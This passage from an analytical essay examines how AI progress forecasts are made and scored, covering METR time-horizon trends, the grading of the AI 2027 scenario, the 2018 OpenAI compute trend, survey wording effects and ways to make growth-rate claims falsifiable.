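To find the error in the rate, an analyst has to measure the starting level again and compare the growth since the start with the forecast growth. With several later measurements, the analyst can distinguish a wrong rate from a jump. Researchers can detect a change in the measure by testing old models on the new tasks, as METR did in January.

Cotra's 24-hour median can be partly broken down in this way. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4.8 hours on the old tasks, so reaching 24 hours by the end of 2026 required doubling every 173 days. On that path, the horizon would have been 21 hours in late November 2026, but METR's figure was then about 40 hours, almost one doubling higher. The January change of tasks, which raised the figure for Opus 4.5 by 11%, explains about 0.15 doublings. A faster rate or a jump early in the year could explain the rest. So could a higher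 starting level, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 extends 1.2 doublings above its estimate.

Cotra abandoned the forecast long before the deadline. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so reaching 24 hours required only one more doubling in almost eleven months. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and gave weight to results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year on the sorts of tasks in METR's suite. Reaching 100 hours would require a doubling about every three and a half months. The November figure is between the two forecasts and closer to the old one on a logarithmic scale, although it comes from different tasks.

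### Turning many targets into one pace

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. It contains dozens of dated details, which the project has used to estimate how fast the world is moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, though results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

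The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and a plain average over all 15 gives 75%. Averaging by category, so that computing power counts only once, gives 58–66%. The graders preferred the category average because they thought the computing power forecasts were less central to the pace of AI progress. One prediction had two grades because it was compared with two baselines. The time horizon at 80% success was moving at 104% of the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace of the published line, which contained an error.

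To turn a pace into a date, the graders stretch the scenario's calendar. If the scenario starts at t₀ and places an event at s, the event now falls at

T = t₀ + (s − t₀) / pace.

January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months of progress takes 32 months, so the events predicted for January 2027 move to December 2027, and those predicted for December 2027 move to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and its estimate after adjusting for that was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

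The stretching assumes that the scenario gets the course of events right and is wrong only about their speed. One commenter on the blog Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of steady progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap after that, and that being right about the first does not make the second likely. This is a strong objection to treating the grade as a test of the scenario's most important claim, because the 2025 predictions cover a period before the leap, and much of that period's progress would have looked the same even if no leap were coming.

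By August the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%. At that pace, the events forecast for January 2027 would happen between March and October 2027. The AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, so some of the change in pace may reflect a different set of predictions. The largest miss was on public awareness of AI, but the graders wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

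An error in the starting level can also produce a low pace. The February grading gave a pace of only 17% for the speed-up that AI provides to AI research. Kokotajlo explained in the comments on Second Thoughts that the slope was similar to the scenario's prediction, but the whole line was lower because the scenario's estimate for early 2025 was too high. Suppose, for illustration, that the predicted rise was from 1.3 to 1.6 and the real figure rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Both rises are 0.30, but measured from the predicted start of 1.3, the real rise is only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

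### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The project's own forecasts changed several times in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. They had switched to METR's revised tasks, added new models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a constant four-month doubling time, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, even if AI progress stayed the same.

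In August the three forecasters published ranges as well as medians.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts can earn very different scores. If an Automated Coder arrives by April 2030, Kokotajlo's 90% scores 0.01 and Lifland's slightly more than 50% scores a little under 0.25. If it does not, Kokotajlo scores 0.81 and Lifland a little over 0.25. But the forecasts apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the forecasters had not made clear before August. If a government imposed a slowdown, the forecasts could not be scored.

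The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused on a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but now all of them expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

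They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If that speed-up were established, a 4% forecast would score 0.92, close to the worst possible. But the 1.7 is an estimate that relies on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a roughly twofold acceleration. If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, a twofold acceleration gives 2^0.8 = 1.7, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration gives 1.2 to 2.4.

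Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually argue that going from superhuman research to superhuman ability in other fields requires data that research alone cannot supply. The METR assessment did not examine that step. A surprise about one milestone is good reason to change its forecast date, but the forecaster has reason to change the next milestone's date only to the extent that they already believed the two were linked.

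### How the form of the question changes the answer

A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. The answers should agree, so someone who gives 2045 to the first question should answer 50% when asked about 2045. But in AI Impacts' first large survey, in 2016, researchers who were asked for probabilities implied later dates than those who were asked for years.

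Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts combine the two forms. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a continuous probability curve to each person's pairs and then merges the curves. This takes judgement, especially when all of a person's answers are below the probability of interest. If a researcher gives an event a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 50, the date by which the event has a 50% chance lies beyond all three answers and comes from the fitted curve.

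The description of the event can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the full automation of all occupations, they gave 2116 as the date for the same 50% chance, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one given in the 2022 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Wording is unlikely to explain that shift, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost identical questions in both years. However, the 2023 survey did reach a wider group of researchers.

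Todd reports that in the newest survey in the series, from December 2024, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize) was about 2054. Todd also writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. When LEAP asked experts in 2025 for the chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, a quarter said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. If the solution holds, an answer of 81% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. A rule that waits for formal validation could delay those scores for years.

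Answers given as years are also harder to average, because a few people name dates centuries away. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public predicted the public's answers to questions about AI with subjective experience. Their predictions had a median of 2050 and a mean of 2118 when the answer was a year, compared with a median of 40% and a mean of 44% when it was a percentage.

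People reporting a survey can also mistake a predicted share of respondents for a probability. LEAP asked its panelists what share of them would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of them would choose the rapid scenario, they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

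In spring 2026 LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success in two ways. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers. The third column of the table extends each group's forecast for 2026 at a constant rate.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | 8 hours at the same rate | Year the group gave for 8 hours |
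|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The public's median answers to the two questions are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens about tenfold after 2026, from eight months to roughly seven years. Some respondents may have expected progress to slow, and the two medians need not come from the same people, but members of the public more likely gave a date without working out what their other answer implied. The forecasts for the end of 2026 were already out of date for many respondents. By Todd's account, AI reached three hours in April.

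## Why the two claims are confused in AI forecasting

Members of the public who answered LEAP's questions gave a time horizon for the end of 2026 that was inconsistent with the date they gave for reaching eight hours. Published AI forecasts often have a similar mismatch. Someone restates past growth in the present tense, which makes it a standing rate, and someone else extends that rate to a date. Each step adds an assumption that the original measurement did not support.

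### How "AI and compute" became a forecast

In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), a study of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The study found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, more than a tenfold increase each year. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, which fits the stated rate.

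In "AI and Compute" (2018), OpenAI wrote that the growth in training compute could last several more years if companies had enough reason to pay for it, but that it expected cost and the physics of chips to end the growth eventually. It concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Arguing against ruling out further growth is a weaker claim than forecasting it. OpenAI also wrote that past trends can't show how long a trend will last.

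The press dropped much of this caution. Synced's headline the next day, *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), is in the present tense and omits the period the trend covers. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* carries the line "Expect trend to continue" under its headline. Carey (2018) kept the condition in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asking what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast and arguing that they would soon become unaffordable.

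OpenAI later changed the doubling times it reported. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the original figures, 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law. The later version gives 3.4 months and two years. The change for Moore's law lowered its implied growth over the same period from 12-fold to sevenfold, which made AI's lead look larger.

### The 2018 rate extended to 2026

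The study includes enough detail to calculate a starting level. AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1,740 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²³ operations, for October 2017. December 2026 is 110 months later, so the 2018 rate implies

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(110/3.4) ≈ 8 × 10³² operations.

A run of that size would keep 26 billion chips busy for a year if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause.

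The largest known run is far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The table compares the dates implied by the 2018 rate with the dates of the first known models at each level.

| Operations in the largest run | Date at the 2018 rate | First known model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | June 2020 | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | February 2021 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
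| 8 × 10³² | December 2026 | none |

Companies publish little about their training runs, so runs larger than Grok 4's may exist. But even a secret run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would be more than a thousand times too small.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan's claim covered only "most" models. Still, most of a leading company's new models used fewer operations than the 2018 rate would have reached in mid-2020.

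The growth rate OpenAI published in 2018 failed almost immediately. OpenAI reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 in 2020, about twice the figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas that rate implied a more than 500-fold increase. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, so ending the series there made the trend steeper. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six, which means it has doubled about every five months.

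Kaplan's disclosure also makes newer compute forecasts harder to score. Epoch AI calculated that, if current trends continued, about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. Counting them requires outside estimates of each model's compute, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that those estimates had been too high for Claude.

Progress in AI capabilities did not slow down along with compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before, with the change in April 2024. Compute is only one input, and companies found other ways to improve their models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. Kaplan uses these models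 to show how much reinforcement learning can add.

The failure of the 2018 rate to continue therefore ruled out any date that depended on compute growing more than tenfold a year, but it did not imply that AI progress would stall or show that compute is unimportant. The compute used in the largest known training runs still grew more than 3,000-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, and nobody can observe what AI would have achieved without that growth.

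### Judging a date by the rate it requires

Forecasters can also start with a date and work out how fast progress would have to be to meet it. In a March 2025 blog post about its policy recommendations to the US government, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do long tasks on its own. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt examined what progress that date would require.

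Greenblatt first had to establish how confident Anthropic was. An earlier essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The recommendations said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post cited the essay as its source but presented this early possibility as the expected date. Greenblatt treated the forecast as a roughly 50% chance.

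Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt constructed some from the *AI 2027* scenario. In Greenblatt's reading, AI in October 2025 had reached the scenario's level for June 2025, and the scenario has powerful AI arriving in September 2027. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027 instead, progress would have to cover 27 months of the scenario in 17 months. On that schedule, AI would need to automate nearly all engineering at AI companies by about the end of 2026.

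Greenblatt put the time horizon on these companies' internal engineering tasks at 1.5 hours in October 2025, half of METR's figure. For Anthropic's date to be right, that horizon would need a doubling time of less than a month. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about five and a half months and gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance.

Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected but much slower than the date required. METR's November 2026 figure was about 40 hours, or 20 hours of internal work by Greenblatt's conversion. That is 3.7 doublings in 13 months, or one every three and a half months. At the expected rate of one doubling every five and a half months, the horizon would have been about 8 hours. At the required rate of one a month, it would have been more than 12,000 hours, or six working years. The conversion is a guess, and Naam found a much larger gap between METR's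 tasks and internal work, which would leave progress even further behind the required pace.

None of this shows yet that the date is wrong. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder is a time horizon of one working year, and METR's measure would now have to double every five or six weeks to reach that by July 2027. A high required rate makes a forecast unlikely but not impossible, because rates can change, as METR's did. Greenblatt proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously lacks the required abilities at the start of July 2027.

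The required rate also depends on the measure. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing what to investigate, and got July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher without assuming that progress would accelerate further. When they extrapolated how much staff say AI speeds up their work, they got mid-2028. Whether a date looks far-fetched can therefore depend on the measure, so both critics and defenders of a date have to show that their measure determines when the outcome arrives.

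### Revised rates and full benchmarks

Analysts have good reason to revise a rate when the data change, but people sometimes credit the original claim with the revised one's success. METR's first report, in March 2025, put the best model's time horizon at about an hour and the doubling time at seven months. Extending that line to November 2026 gives three doublings, or 8 hours. METR found about 40 hours, although it had changed its tasks since then. The claim that time horizons grow exponentially held up, but the seven-month doubling time gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of five. Saying that "METR's trend held" doesn't distinguish between the two claims.

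A rate can also become impossible to observe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the benchmark's limit fifteen months later. Scores near the top of such a scale can suggest a slowdown that isn't happening. If a model's odds of success doubled every three months, its score would rise from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The quarterly gains would shrink from a peak of 17 points to 3 while the odds kept doubling.

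Once models reach the limit of what a benchmark can measure, it provides only a lower bound on their ability. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That was enough to confirm a dated target of 10 hours, but it couldn't test a doubling time, since a true horizon of 16 or 60 hours would have produced the same report. Believers in the trend could assume it was continuing, while sceptics could point out that nobody had measured further growth.

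The measure also has a hidden dependence on how much computing power testers allow. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the usual limits changes how capable the models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. If testers raise the limit between two measurements, some of the apparent growth comes from the extra computing power.

### When a threshold stands in for an outcome

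Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had probably not happened by the autumn, though the details were complicated, and doubted that the number meant much. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet employees estimated that it made them only 20–40% more productive. Even if AI had reached 90% on time, productivity could have risen only modestly.

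Similarly, AI can speed up engineering more than it speeds up AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at AI companies 1.6 times as fast, but sped up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is just part of the labour, and developing new algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. Algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. Predicting when engineers will work twice as fast is therefore different from predicting when AI progress will double its pace. METR's November estimate for Anthropic concerned the pace of progress, which is why it surprised forecasters so much.

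Time horizons are easy to misread in the same way. A model with a horizon of one working month succeeds half the time on METR tasks that take people a month, but readers may conclude that it can replace an employee for a month. The trend line also can't show how much of the progress carries over to work where success is slow to confirm, such as Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction.

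Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian found. A forecaster who says only two doublings remain before some outcome assumes that those two will be about as hard as the earlier ones.

### Intuition about exponential growth

People who accept a growth rate can still badly underestimate where it leads. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested this in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They showed participants a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. Adding the latest yearly increase five times gives only 613. In tasks like this, two thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth did not help.

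This bias may explain why many people accept a short doubling time and then name a date that is far too late. It explains less about the errors of forecasters who do the calculation. Cotra extended METR's line by formula in January 2026 and still forecast too low, mainly because growth was faster than the assumed rate. Correct arithmetic can also produce a forecast that is too high. Anyone who extended the 2018 compute trend this way would have overshot by a factor of more than a million.

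### Runchey's complaint

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Matt Runchey argues that METR has committed itself to an exponential curve and a doubling time for its trend, but has never said which observations would make it abandon the curve instead of adjusting the doubling time.

Runchey prefers a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. For the logarithm of the time horizon, H, it can take the form

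H(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + D(t_c − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ).

Here t_c is a critical date on which the system changes its behaviour. If B is negative and m is between 0 and 1, growth keeps speeding up as that date approaches. The cosine adds alternating spurts and pauses that come increasingly close together. The forecast fails if the date passes without a change, but it can also fail earlier, if the fitted m is outside that range or the spurts and pauses are missing. Runchey did not fit the model, because METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters, but promised to drop the idea if a competent analyst tried to fit it within a year and it failed in either of these earlier ways.

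The complaint is partly right, because METR kept the exponential curve when the seven-month doubling time failed. A forecaster who can always revise the doubling time and keep the curve is claiming only that growth is exponential at some rate, and almost any growing series fits that description over a year or two.

Sornette's model doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the critical date passes and nothing happens, an analyst can refit the curve and announce a later date. Only a promise in advance not to do so prevents this, and a forecaster can make the same promise about an exponential. Runchey also suggests that the time horizon, H, would stop being finite at the critical date. In the formula, H reaches the finite value A at that date, and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

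A published rate with error bars already rules out many outcomes, which is the best reply to Runchey. In January 2026 METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Applied to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, that range implies a horizon between 25 and 55 hours in late November 2026. METR found about 40 hours, whereas a measurement of 5 or 300 hours would have been strong evidence against the rate.

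This answers the objection that no evidence could count against the rate, but not the objection about the curve. After a measurement of 5 hours, people could still have argued about whether METR should look for a new rate or give up on exponential growth. METR's interval also describes how precisely METR had measured past growth. It becomes a forecast only if someone claims that the growth will continue. As a forecast, it is too narrow because it leaves out future shocks and the error in the starting level.

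A forecaster could meet the complaint with a claim like this one:

> On 20 November 2026, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured for a public model was about 40 hours. On the same tasks and with the same limit on computing power, the longest horizon will double about every 3.6 months, reaching about 400 hours on 20 November 2027. I will count this rate as wrong if the measurement is below 200 hours or above 800. I will then estimate a new rate, once, and publish a forecast for the following year with the same tolerance. If that forecast misses in the same direction, I will stop assuming a constant doubling time. If METR can publish only a lower bound, the claim will remain undecided unless that bound is above 800 hours.

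The 400-hour figure assumes one doubling every 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings in 12 months, and the tolerance is one doubling in either direction. Suppose that measurement errors and ordinary shocks together have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. A correct rate would then fail the test about 15% of the time, but it would miss on the same side two years in a row only about 1% of the time if the errors in the two years were independent. If growth returned to one doubling every seven months, the expected value would be about 130 hours, and the claimed rate would fail the test about 80% of the time.

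The tolerance also covers minor interruptions. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, according to Faisal. At the claimed rate, a six-week delay across the whole industry would set the trend back by about 0.4 doublings. To exclude a longer, deliberate pause, a forecaster would have to add that condition now and define it by something others can check, such as a law forbidding training runs above a stated size.
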